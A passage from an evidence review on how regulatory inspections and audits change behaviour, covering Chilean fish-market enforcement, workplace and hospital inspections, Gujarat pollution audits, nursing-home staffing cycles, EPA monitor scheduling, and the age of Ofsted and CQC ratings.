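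Inspections cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by about 18 percentage points, compared with markets that had none. When the researchers counted hidden and "frozen" hake as well, the effect shrank to 13 points and was no longer statistically significant. The type of schedule seemed to make a large difference:

| Inspections | Change in share of stalls selling any hake, in percentage points | Standard error |
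|---|---|---|
| Predictable days | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Varying days | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| More than one visit a week | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| One visit a week | −16.2 | 9.0 |

If predictability made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first two rows would arise by chance about one time in 28. That is fair evidence for varying the days, but the true effect of unpredictable inspections could be anything from under 1 point to almost 38. The gap between frequent and infrequent visits is much weaker evidence, because one that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The figures show only that extra visits brought no detectable benefit, although Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that frequent audits were less effective.

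Predictable visits fail because vendors can plan around them. If inspectors come to a vendor's Wednesday market every week, the vendor can sell hake at a different market on Fridays.

The researchers had expected frequent visits to work better, according to an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak's *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (2018). They concluded that extra visits could backfire because each one also teaches the vendor how inspectors work. For example, if an inspector never opens the cooler behind the price board, the vendor learns to keep the hake there.

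Their model of this is simple. Let v be the profit from selling hake on a given day, p the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit, F the fine, c the cost of concealment, and g the chance that concealment defeats an inspector who does come. Then a vendor can expect:

- from selling openly, v − pF
- from selling in secret, v − pF(1 − g) − c
- from not selling, 0

In the simulations, the fine is 18, concealment costs 0.1 and the profit averages 1. If a vendor puts the chance of a visit at 10%, her expected payoff from selling openly is 1 − (0.1 × 18) = −0.8, so she does not sell. Selling in secret is no better until she learns to fool inspectors. Once she has seen enough inspections to fool 70% of inspectors, the highest rate the simulations allow, her expected payoff from selling in secret is 1 − (1.8 × 0.3) − 0.1 = 0.36, and she starts selling again.

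The same visits also teach her that inspectors come often. If her estimate of the chance of a visit rises to 20%, selling in secret is worth 1 − (3.6 × 0.3) − 0.1 = −0.18 and she stops. More visits can therefore raise or lower illegal sales, depending on whether she learns faster about the inspectors' habits or about how often they come. Even in the researchers' own simulations, the harm from frequent visits is temporary. Frequent inspection does better at first, worse from about the twelfth to the twenty-fourth of thirty periods, and better again in the long run, when vendors have no more tricks to learn.

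The shoppers' observations fit this account. In the 2018 version, the share of hake sellers who offered it "frozen" rose from 1.5% at the start of September to 71% in the last week. Real August stock should have run down over the month, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" fish. Many vendors told the shoppers that the fish was fresh. In markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected one, the shoppers found neither trick.

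Hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other schedule. This is the most direct evidence that sellers learn evasion from this combination, but it is based on fewer than thirty sightings, because shoppers came across hidden hake in only 3% to 4% of cases in inspected areas. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also registered the trial but did not specify their tests of the learning model in advance.

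Vendors could learn the tricks because the inspectors' method stayed the same. An extra visit by someone who opened the cooler, or who refused to accept the story about August, would have taught the vendors something different. The experiment varied the timing of inspections but not their content, so it is evidence against repeating a weak check more often. Varying the days also added about 10% to the cost, according to the agency's records, because inspectors had to be on call for longer.

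### Whether an inspection makes a workplace safer

An inspection with an unreliable verdict may still be worth having if it leads the inspected place to improve. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) tested this in California by comparing 409 workplaces randomly selected for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. In a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The team found no sign that inspections harmed sales, jobs or business survival.

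The same three researchers later studied a much larger lottery, in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose among the country's most dangerous workplaces outside construction for inspection. Arnold Ventures supported the work, and its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen cut injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3%, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the foundation calls the result "highly suggestive" but not yet strong evidence.

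The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces on their list. Among those they did reach, injuries fell by 4%, or 0.8 per inspection. They also inspected 24% of the workplaces that weren't chosen within the following three years, which further narrows the gap between the two groups. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if the effect is real, the agency paid roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, which is probably good value.

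The larger study suggests that the Californian figure of 9% may be too high, although the workplaces and the measures of injury differed. It also gives little information about how long the benefit lasts. An average drop of 3% over four years could mean a steady 3% each year, or 12% in the first year and nothing after that. A regulator could wait years before returning if the first pattern held, but would have reason to return within months if the second did.

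These lotteries compared all the inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, whatever the inspectors found, so they did not test how far anyone should trust a pass. Some of the benefit presumably came from workplaces that inspectors required to fix a hazard, and a workplace with a clean report may have changed nothing.

There is much less evidence from health care. SUPPORT Summaries' *Do external inspections of compliance with standards improve quality of care* (2016) summarises a 2011 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review found two usable studies of external inspection. One tracked infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, in English hospitals before and after a national inspection programme began, and showed no effect. The other was a randomised trial of an accreditation programme in 20 South African public hospitals. Hospitals in the programme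 came to comply with its standards better than the others did, but the two groups performed similarly on eight separate measures of quality, including patient satisfaction and the completeness of medical records.

SUPPORT Summaries rates the certainty of this evidence as very low and calls the effect of inspection uncertain. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (Brubakk, Vist and colleagues, 2015) found no controlled trial besides the South African one. It mentions an earlier review of 56 articles that reported a positive effect, but most of those articles had only asked staff, patients and others for their opinions. Opinions and compliance scores are not enough because, as the South African hospitals show, a hospital can get better at meeting a standard without giving noticeably better care. An auditor who returns to check the same standard will record only the improvement in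 compliance.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All the inspectors discussed so far worked for a public agency or an accreditation body. In many industries the audited company hires the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order had required the state's most polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Auditors spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

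The scheme had reasonable safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

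The trial covered 473 plants around two cities for two years. The researchers changed four things for a randomly chosen half:

- chance decided which auditor each plant got
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees
- engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without notice and typically ten days after the audit
- in the second year, the auditor's pay rose or fell with how closely the readings matched these back-checks

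Near the end of the second year, engineers made the same back-checks at a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed the plant to be within the legal limit. Suspiciously many readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without looking too good. Under the new system, the rate of false compliance was 23 percentage points lower, or about 80%. Audit readings under the old system were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-checks, and the new system closed between 50% and 70% of that gap.

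Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found the improvement. The same firm reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen it than at plants that had, so a few bad auditors are unlikely to explain the old results.

The reform also reduced pollution itself. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants and found that they were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the reform. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so an honest report put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk. An audit can evidently change behaviour for at least half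 a year after the auditor leaves, provided that someone acts on the auditor's report.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every treated plant received all four. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that honest sampling added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the extra fee was only about 21,000. They also found non-experimental signs that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They argue that the changes depend on each other, since a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would do little if leniency still won an auditor more business.

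Two features of the data complicate the result. Roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, though the researchers tested several corrections for this. Plants in both groups also knew in advance when the auditor would visit, but not when the back-check would happen. A plant could run its filters for the auditor and switch them off afterwards, which would make the auditor's honest reading look false. Duflo and colleagues expected any such behaviour to be more common under the reform, because plants there faced a real threat of an honest bad reading, so it would have made the reform look less effective than it was.

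Under Gujarat's old system, auditors already visited three times a year, yet the regulator still found their reports too unreliable to use for enforcement. More frequent audits may not fix this, because auditors who all depend on the plant for their fee tend to err in the same direction. The reform package, which included back-checks on one reading in five by people the plant did not pay, improved accuracy far more than a fourth visit under the old system plausibly could have.

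### Why surprise mattered in Chile but not in Denmark

The Danish and Chilean trials' results on surprise seem to conflict, but the researchers measured different things. Ehlers and colleagues counted the faults that surveyors found, whereas Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak sent shoppers to see what vendors were doing. If they had relied on the inspectors' findings instead, much of the "frozen" hake would have passed as legal stock, and compliance would have appeared to improve during September.

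The settings also differed. A vendor could learn the inspectors' routine within a couple of weeks, but a hospital had only one survey and a single false date, so it had no pattern to learn. The vendor stood to lose two weeks' earnings, while the hospital stood to lose nothing. Concealment was also easier at a stall, where a vendor can move a fish into a cooler in seconds. A hospital can tidy a ward in a day, but it cannot quickly change how two hundred nurses identify patients before giving them drugs.

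If both results are right, surprise may add little to what inspectors detect on one visit but still affect what people do on all the other days. In models of random inspection, this effect is the main benefit of surprise. The Danish trial could not have found it, because the surveyors came once and nobody looked again. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, the plan for an Australian study, similarly criticises the Danish researchers for not examining whether unannounced surveys change a hospital's safety culture.

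The Chilean result comes from one month, one product and an offence that a shopper could detect by asking for a fish. A hospital trial that could settle the question would randomly vary how much notice hospitals get, publish the results so that managers cared about them, and have someone other than the surveyors measure care between visits. Australia is no longer a promising place for such a trial because, after testing short-notice assessment in 2017, it made the method compulsory for every public and private hospital, leaving none with announced dates for comparison.

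## How organisations behave between inspections

Few organisations have an outside observer between inspections. The mystery shoppers in Chile observed fish stalls on ordinary days, but only for a month. To follow an organisation from one inspection to the next, researchers need data that are collected whether or not an inspector is there. In the United States, they have used payroll records to study nursing homes and satellite data to study air pollution.

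### Staffing between visits to American nursing homes

A 1987 American law requires state agencies to inspect every nursing home without notice at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) describes how these inspections work. Inspectors stay for about five days. They can cite a home for more than 200 kinds of fault, and cite 5.5 on average. The home must then file a plan to correct the faults, and inspectors return up to three times to check that it has done so, nearly always within 20 weeks. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, publishes the findings and gives them the most weight in each home's star rating.

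Even when inspections are unannounced, managers can often estimate when the next one will come from the time since the last. About 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. For roughly 35 weeks after an inspection, the chance of another full one in any given week is close to zero, and then it climbs steeply. Gandhi and colleagues found that the time since the last visit also predicted the next one well at New York restaurants, mines, public housing and factories that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

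Most earlier research on how health-care providers respond to inspections looked at the visit and the days around it, as Barnett, Olenski and Jena did in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017). Gandhi and colleagues followed nursing homes through the whole inspection cycle, using payroll records from 15,715 homes from 2017 to 2019. Homes have to send the government these records, which list every care worker's daily shifts. The researchers combined nine measures into a single index of "effort", giving more weight to measures that moved closely with the others. The index includes the use of antipsychotic drugs and physical restraints, but mostly reflects hours of staff time per resident. They compared each home's effort in every week of the cycle with its effort in week 30.

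An organisation's effort jumps in the week of the inspection. It then declines for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may still return to check corrections, and stays low through the middle of the cycle. It climbs again from about week 35, as the next inspection becomes likely. In daily records, staffing drops as soon as the last return visit is over.

Staffing at homes jumps nationally in inspection week. The extra staff stay for about four days, and the average inspection lasts five. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that homes call people in to help the inspectors with tours, interviews and questions. That reason is fairly innocent, but the inspectors still see a better-staffed home than its residents usually do.

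Deaths followed the same cycle. The researchers linked nearly 17 million nursing-home stays between 2013 and 2019 to Medicare death records. Patients were most likely to survive the next four weeks when effort was high, and least likely in the middle of the cycle. An increase in effort of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a home's effort normally varies from week to week) was associated with 5.4% fewer deaths.

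The swings over a cycle are much smaller than that, on the order of a tenth of a standard deviation. About 4.1% of patients die in any four weeks, so a swing of that size changes the death rate by about 0.02 percentage points, or two deaths in every 10,000 patients. No family could notice this difference in one home, but it adds up across the more than one million residents of American nursing homes.

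Nearly all the effect was among patients in their first 90 days, many of whom were recovering from a hospital stay. It was also concentrated in for-profit homes, which changed their effort somewhat more. The pattern was similar for survival over 8, 12 or 26 weeks, so the extra effort did more than postpone deaths by a few days. Residents also needed more help with eating and using the toilet in the middle of the cycle, though the pattern for pressure ulcers was weaker.

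### Other explanations for the cycle

If homes were tipped off about an inspection, their staffing would rise just before it. Gandhi and colleagues obtained inspection start dates through a freedom-of-information request and found that the rise began when the inspectors arrived. The rise seems to come before inspections in the public files because those list only the day each inspection ended. Inspectors also cited slightly more faults when they came early in the cycle, about 0.1 more for a visit ten weeks sooner, which suggests that they caught some homes less prepared. These tests are good evidence against widespread tip-offs, though a few well-connected homes could still receive warnings without affecting a national average.

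Seasonal changes are unlikely to explain the increase in effort, because the researchers compared homes within the same calendar week, when some had recently been inspected and others were awaiting a visit. A bad flu season would affect both groups alike. Effort also increased more quickly in states with shorter inspection cycles, as one would expect if managers were responding to the chance of a visit.

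Changes in the mix of patients over the inspection cycle could explain the pattern in deaths but not the one in staffing. To check for such changes, the researchers predicted each patient's survival from facts recorded before admission, such as age and diagnosis. The average prediction barely changed over the cycle, and they could rule out shifts of more than 0.02% among all the patients in a home. Homes might still have selected patients by some kind of frailty that the records miss, so the researchers also ran a test that ignored which home a patient had entered. It used only the patient's home address and how recently inspectors had visited the homes nearby, and survival still followed the inspection cycle.

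The extra effort late in the cycle puts more staff on duty and fewer patients die, but residents lose this benefit when the home cuts back. The staffing data do not show whether other improvements last. For example, a fire door repaired because of an inspection stays repaired after the extra nurses leave. The data also do not show whether homes at their low point are still better than they would be without inspections.

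### What less predictable visits might save

No state has tried truly unpredictable inspections, so the researchers had to simulate them. In their model, a manager chooses each week how much effort to make. Effort costs more per unit at higher levels, and sudden changes cost extra because they require overtime, hiring or layoffs. The manager's reward is fewer citations if inspectors come that week. The inspectors' findings depend partly on the home's underlying quality and partly on a running total of recent effort:

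running total = 0.75 × this week's effort + 0.25 × last week's running total

Gandhi and colleagues estimated these weights from past inspections. Effort made four weeks before a visit counts for only 0.75 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.3% of the total. A manager who expects no inspectors for months therefore gains almost nothing from extra effort now. She starts increasing effort somewhat before the likely dates only because a sudden increase would be expensive.

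Spreading the risk of a visit evenly works better because, in the staffing data, effort less than doubles when the weekly chance of an inspection doubles. Suppose, for illustration, that effort equals the square root of the percentage chance of a visit. A home that faces a 4% chance in half the weeks and none in the rest averages an effort of (2 + 0)/2 = 1. A home that faces a 2% chance every week averages about 1.41, although it gets the same number of visits on average.

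Gandhi and colleagues ran the model under several schedules and converted the change in effort into deaths avoided:

| Schedule | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information in an average week |
|---|---|---|
| Present number of visits, present timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Present number, unpredictable timing | 978 | 54.8% |
| Present number, fixed dates that homes know | 771 | 56.3% |
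| 25% more visits, present timing | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| 25% more visits, unpredictable timing | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Unpredictable inspection timing saves 92 more lives a year than the present schedule, an increase of about 10%. However, the regulator can account for less of the variation in homes' quality, because some homes go longer without a visit. The share it can account for falls by 1.5 percentage points, or 2.7% of its present level. To prefer the present schedule, a regulator would have to value each percentage point of that share at about 62 lives a year.

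Inspecting 25% more often would save more lives, 226 a year, but state agencies reportedly struggle to carry out even the inspections the law requires. On the same figures, that increase would save 247 lives if visits were unpredictable and 202 if homes knew the dates.

The total of 886 is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 841 to 930 suggests, because the interval reflects uncertainty in the model's estimated parameters but not in its assumptions. One assumption is that no schedule would change behaviour during the weeks when inspectors may return to check corrections. When the researchers left those weeks out of the simulation, the estimate rose to 1,402 lives. The proportional gain from unpredictability was about 10% in both versions, though a draft from the previous year, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), put it at 12.2%. The model also leaves out lives saved because homes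 correct the faults inspectors find or because families use the published results, so the full benefit of inspections may be larger.

The law also requires a visit at least every 15 months. If every home had the same chance of a visit each week and visits came every 53 weeks on average, more than a quarter of homes would wait longer than that. A state could make its visits less regular within the limit, but it would then get only part of the simulated gain. The limit also protects residents of a bad home from going two or three years without a visit by chance, a risk that the average number of lives saved does not reflect.

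### How quickly an inspection result goes out of date

Gandhi and colleagues use the same model to estimate how fast a home's quality changes, excluding the effort that managers adjust to the inspection calendar. They divide this quality into a permanent part, which makes some homes consistently better than others, and a part that drifts. The permanent part accounts for about 47% of the variation. The drifting part moves about 5% of the way back to the home's norm each week, while new shocks push it up or down.

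These estimates imply a correlation between a home's true quality on one day and its true quality later. A correlation of 1 would mean that homes kept exactly the same relative positions, and 0 that the earlier quality was no guide at all. It works out at:

- 0.73 after three months
- 0.60 after six months
- 0.50 after one year
- never less than 0.47, however long the wait

So an inspection result would lose much of its value within six months but keep some indefinitely. The daughter in the care-home example would have learned something from the eighteen-month-old rating about what the home was usually like, but almost nothing about whether it was having a good or bad year. Real inspections measure quality imperfectly, so she would have learned somewhat less than these correlations suggest.

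The figures for the first few months after an inspection are especially uncertain because the researchers had no full inspections three months apart to compare. They compared consecutive inspections 45 to 65 weeks apart and estimated the early decline by assuming that quality drifts at a steady rate. Staffing records do cover those months and show effort falling, but they measure what homes put into care, not its quality as an inspector would judge it.

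### Air pollution on days when the monitors are off

Nursing homes have to guess when inspectors will come, but American cities have known for years when many air-quality monitors would be running. The Clean Air Act requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below national limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for highways. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that staff must take to a laboratory, which makes daily sampling expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore lets many sites sample on only one day in six, which roughly halves the cost of a site. It publishes the dates for the whole year in advance.

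*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day. The paper used readings from 2001 to 2013 from a NASA satellite that passes over the same places at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the monitors are on. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It stayed level over the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth.

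Weather and traffic are unlikely to explain the gap, because they do not normally follow a six-day cycle and monitoring days rotate through the week. Zou also looked for the gap where nobody would have a reason to create one. He found none around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly sampled on the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor was in use and disappeared afterwards. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the monitoring schedule caused the gap.

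When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been running and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore probably been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than shifting them to unmonitored ones. The monitors made the air cleaner, but only on the one day in six when they ran.

The gap appeared mostly when a county was at risk of breaking the limits. It exceeded 7% if the county's particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. If the level had been far below the limit, there was no gap. If pollution at ground level differed by the same 7%, a monitor that recorded a passing average of 14.7 in such a month would have missed a true average of about 15.6. One month has little effect on the outcome because the EPA judges counties on a three-year average, but the readings are least accurate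 where compliance is most in doubt.

Factories could hardly have coordinated this by themselves, because they do not usually see the previous month's readings. Local governments do see them, and can also issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings and found that they were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day, so the schedule influenced roughly 100 of them. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories. These plants run at about 60% of capacity on average, so they can probably move production by a day more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock.

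Monitors that ran one day in three showed a gap of less than 0.3%, which could easily be chance. This suggests that more frequent checks can make gaming harder, whereas extra visits to Chile's fish markets brought no detectable benefit. A vendor can keep a fish in a cooler through any number of visits, but a factory that cuts production every third day loses twice as much output as one that cuts it every sixth. However, the EPA did not assign the schedules at random and tended to monitor more polluted areas more often. Zou also found signs of gaming at some one-in-three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

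Zou doubts that random monitoring dates would stay secret, because technicians have to plan their fieldwork and the local governments that would need to know the dates are among those with a reason to keep readings low. He instead favours replacing filters with instruments that measure the air continuously, which leaves no unmonitored days to exploit. At the pace when he wrote, the EPA's network would not complete that change until about 2035.

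### Improvements that outlast the visit

Improvements in nursing-home staffing and air pollution fade once the check is over, but some studies of hospitals suggest that preparing for an assessment can do lasting good. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies that examined patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and no study concluded that accreditation did harm overall.

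That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The studies that linked accreditation to lower death rates came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Several of them compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards to hospitals that complied poorly. A well-run hospital is likely to do well on an accreditation survey and to have fewer deaths, even if the survey changes nothing. These studies therefore support using the survey result as a sign of quality, but they are weak evidence that accreditation improved quality.

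Comparing the same hospitals over time avoids that problem. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* compared South Korean hospitals before and after accreditation. Afterwards, fewer patients died within 30 days of admission for a heart attack or stroke, although staffing levels and patients' characteristics had not changed significantly. Hospitals that met the criteria for patient care also had lower death rates than those that did not, which is consistent with better procedures saving lives. But treatment for heart attacks and strokes may have been improving everywhere in those years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that trend from the effect of accreditation.

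The Korean result is compatible with the American nursing-home cycle, because hospitals could improve while preparing for accreditation, slip back a little afterwards, and still end up better than they started. Organisations probably keep more of a gain when it costs less to maintain. A nursing home saves money every week that it runs with fewer nurses, and a factory earns more by returning to full production, but a hospital that has learned to treat strokes faster saves little by slowing down again.

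## How well ratings hold up as they age

Payroll records and satellites can track an organisation from week to week, but people choosing a school or care home usually see only its published rating. When a regulator reinspects hundreds of places with the same rating, it learns how often that rating still holds. England offers two large examples. The government deliberately stopped routine inspections of its top-rated schools for eight years, and the care regulator fell behind on its visits.

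### Schools that inspectors left alone

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to give each school one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In 2012 the government exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection, to reduce their burden and give them more freedom. It ended the exemption in November 2020, and normal inspections resumed in September 2021. Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) covers 371 of these schools that had a full inspection in 2021/22, on average more than 13 years after their last. Of these, 17% stayed outstanding, 62% dropped to good, and 21% dropped to requires improvement or inadequate.

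The deterioration rate implied by these figures depends on what counts as failure. If outstanding schools lost their grade at a constant rate and never regained it, a rate of about 0.14 a year would leave 17% still outstanding after 13 years. This treats a drop from outstanding to good as failure, even though the school is still good. If only a fall below good counts as failure, 79% avoided it and the rate is about 0.018 a year, more than seven times lower.

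Both rates are based on grades for education as a whole, including the curriculum, behaviour and leadership, so neither measures safety. The judgement closest to safety was on safeguarding, a school's arrangements for protecting pupils from harm, which inspectors found effective in 97% of the 371 schools. Far more schools lost the top grade than failed this basic requirement, so the 83% that were no longer outstanding are a poor guide to how many had become unsafe.

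### Why a lost grade need not mean a decline

The 371 schools were not a random sample, since Ofsted first visited those that had waited longest. FFT Education Datalab (2022), a research group that analyses school data, found that among 104 formerly outstanding secondary schools reinspected that year, those that had waited longest were more likely to keep the top grade. Almost half had gone at least 14 years without an inspection, and 35% of those kept it. Since 26 of the 104 schools kept it in total, the figure for the rest must have been only about 15%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if quality simply decayed with time.

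The most likely reason is that Ofsted had already removed many of the weaker schools from the group. During the exemption, it could still inspect a school if test results, staffing data or complaints raised concerns, or if the school changed significantly. It carried out about 2,900 such inspections, and the school lost its top grade in 71% of them. Schools that went 14 years without a visit had given Ofsted little cause for concern. They also had better exam results in 2022 than the other formerly outstanding schools, which suggests they were stronger.

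The criteria had changed too. When the exemption ended, 82% of the 3,400 exempt schools had never been inspected under either of Ofsted's two latest sets of criteria, and about a fifth had earned their grade in a shorter, lighter inspection between 2006 and 2009. Ofsted's 2019 criteria put more emphasis on the curriculum. Tes' *Less than 2 in 5 'good and improving' schools* (2023) looked at schools that inspectors had described as good and possibly on their way to outstanding. These schools were more than twice as likely to get the top grade if inspectors judged them under the old criteria. This is decent evidence that the test had become harder, although the schools judged under each set of criteria may also have differed.

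Some of the first grades may have been wrong. Imagine 1,000 schools, of which 200 are truly outstanding. Inspectors give the top grade to 80% of those and, by mistake, to 10% of the others, so 160 + 80 = 240 schools hold it. If new teams inspected all 240 the next day with the same accuracy, only 128 + 8 = 136 would keep the grade, and 43% would lose it even though no school had changed.

Now suppose the criteria have also tightened, so that inspectors give the top grade to half of the truly outstanding schools and 3% of the rest. About 82 of the 240 schools would keep the grade, a loss of 66%, again without any school getting worse. These numbers are invented, so we can't use them to work out how much of the real 83% loss came from deterioration, but they show that errors and stricter criteria could account for a large part of it.

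Even a real decline is hard to date after 13 years. Schools Week's *Outstanding schools not inspected for 15 years downgraded in first Ofsted reports* quotes a caveat in inspectors' reports that the new judgements reflect "changes that may have happened at any point since the last inspection". A school may have declined in 2010 under a head teacher who left long ago, then partly recovered, or it may have declined only recently. The two inspections would look the same, so they can't show how much the old grade misled parents who relied on it in 2012 compared with those who did in 2020.

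### The same grade, two years later

Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) gives figures over three years for schools that were outstanding at their previous inspection. The figures include a few types of school that were never exempt from routine inspection.

| School year | Full inspections of outstanding schools | Kept the grade | Became good | Fell lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 419 | 16% | 61% | 22% |
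| 2022/23 | 579 | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| 2023/24 | 1,214 | 39% | 55% | 6% |

The share of "outstanding" schools that kept the grade more than doubled in two years. Whittaker asked Ofsted, head teachers and researchers about the rise in late 2024 for *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*. Ofsted could give "no clear reason", but thought that events it held in 2023 to explain the new criteria might have helped. The head of a group of schools said that inspectors had made no allowance for the pandemic in 2021. Another argued that new criteria are always strict at first and that schools then "learn to play the game".

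Two people, including the education researcher John Jerrim, suspected that inspectors had become more reluctant to downgrade schools after the death of Ruth Perry, a head teacher. A coroner had ruled that an inspection contributed to her death. Jerrim also pointed to the order of the visits, because Ofsted had started with the schools that had waited longest.

The order of visits cannot be the whole explanation, because Ofsted's results also improved for every other group of schools, including those previously graded inadequate. Among schools previously graded good, the share that were downgraded fell from 39% to 22% over the same two years. Recovery from the pandemic, familiarity with the criteria and gentler inspectors could each produce a general improvement, and the figures cannot separate their effects. The first two would be changes in the schools, or at least in how they presented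 themselves, and the third would be a change in the inspectors.

Over all three years, 30% of the formerly exempt schools kept their grade at a full inspection. This is a better summary than the first year's 17%, but it still reflects other factors as well as deterioration. A deterioration rate calculated from 2021/22 alone would have been far too high for the schools that inspectors reached later.

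One comparison holds the year and the criteria fixed. Ofsted also makes shorter, ungraded visits, in which inspectors judge whether a school would probably keep its grade at a full inspection. In 2023/24 they had doubts about 38% of the outstanding schools that had been exempt from regular inspection and 26% of those that had not. The gap could mean that regular inspection helps schools keep up their standards, but it could equally reflect the type of school, because the schools that were never exempt were nurseries, special schools and schools for pupils outside mainstream education.

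### Care ratings that nobody renewed

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and adult social care in England and uses the same four grades. In 2024 the government asked Dr Penelope Dash to review how well it was working, and the Department of Health and Social Care examined ten years of the regulator's records for her review. The department's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024) found that the average rating was two years old in 2020 and about three years and eleven months old in July 2024. The CQC suspended routine inspections when the pandemic began and never caught up. It carried out 15,757 inspections that led to a rating in 2019, but only 6,734 in 2023. Over roughly the same period, the share of services that had never had a rating rose from 13% to 19%.

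Outstanding ratings were the oldest, at four years and eleven months on average, while inadequate ones averaged one year, because the CQC returns sooner to places it worries about. That is a sensible use of inspectors, but it means a family choosing between two care homes may be comparing a recent bad report with a good one from five years ago.

This policy can also make a whole sector look better than it is. Ofsted, too, inspects weak schools more often, and points out that this gives them more chances to improve their grade than strong schools have to lose theirs. The share of English schools whose latest grade was good or outstanding rose from 68% in 2010 to 90% in 2024. Some of that rise probably reflects real improvement, but Ofsted cannot say how much.

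Even the average of almost four years understates how old the evidence is. After an inspection that covers only some topics, the CQC carries forward its earlier judgements on the others and puts the new date on the overall rating. Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester had an overall rating dated 2023, but three of the five judgements behind it came from 2019. DHSC could not establish how common this was. Its officials also counted a rating's age from publication rather than from the visit, which leaves out the time a hospital waits for its report. According to NHS Alliance's *CQC inspections are still not fit for purpose* (2026), a survey of health-service leaders, some hospital trusts wait more than a year.

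The daughter in the care-home example was fairly lucky that the rating she relied on was only eighteen months old. In June 2024, CQC put the average age of a residential care rating at 3.4 years, and the oldest rating of any kind, for Crawley Hospital, dated from June 2014.

### Where the backlog stands in 2026

The situation in care homes has probably not improved much since the Dash review. Eichler's *Five thousand care homes uninspected for five years, analysis reveals* (2026) reported that 5,429 of England's 13,475 care homes had gone without a full inspection since the end of February 2021. Hybrid's *Over 500 care homes in England waiting 8 years for inspection* puts the average wait at more than four years. The figures from 2024 and 2026 are only roughly comparable, because a partial inspection can also produce a new rating, so a home's rating may be more recent than its last full inspection.

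The assessment backlog is worse for care that people receive at home. Townson (2026), in *Unseen & Unrated*, analysed the CQC's public data for the Homecare Association, which represents homecare companies. In May 2026, 36.9% of community care services had never been assessed and another 46.6% had a rating at least four years old. Together these made up 83.5% of services, up from 60% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The association wants the government to pay for more assessments, so it has a reason to stress the backlog, but the counts come from the regulator's records.

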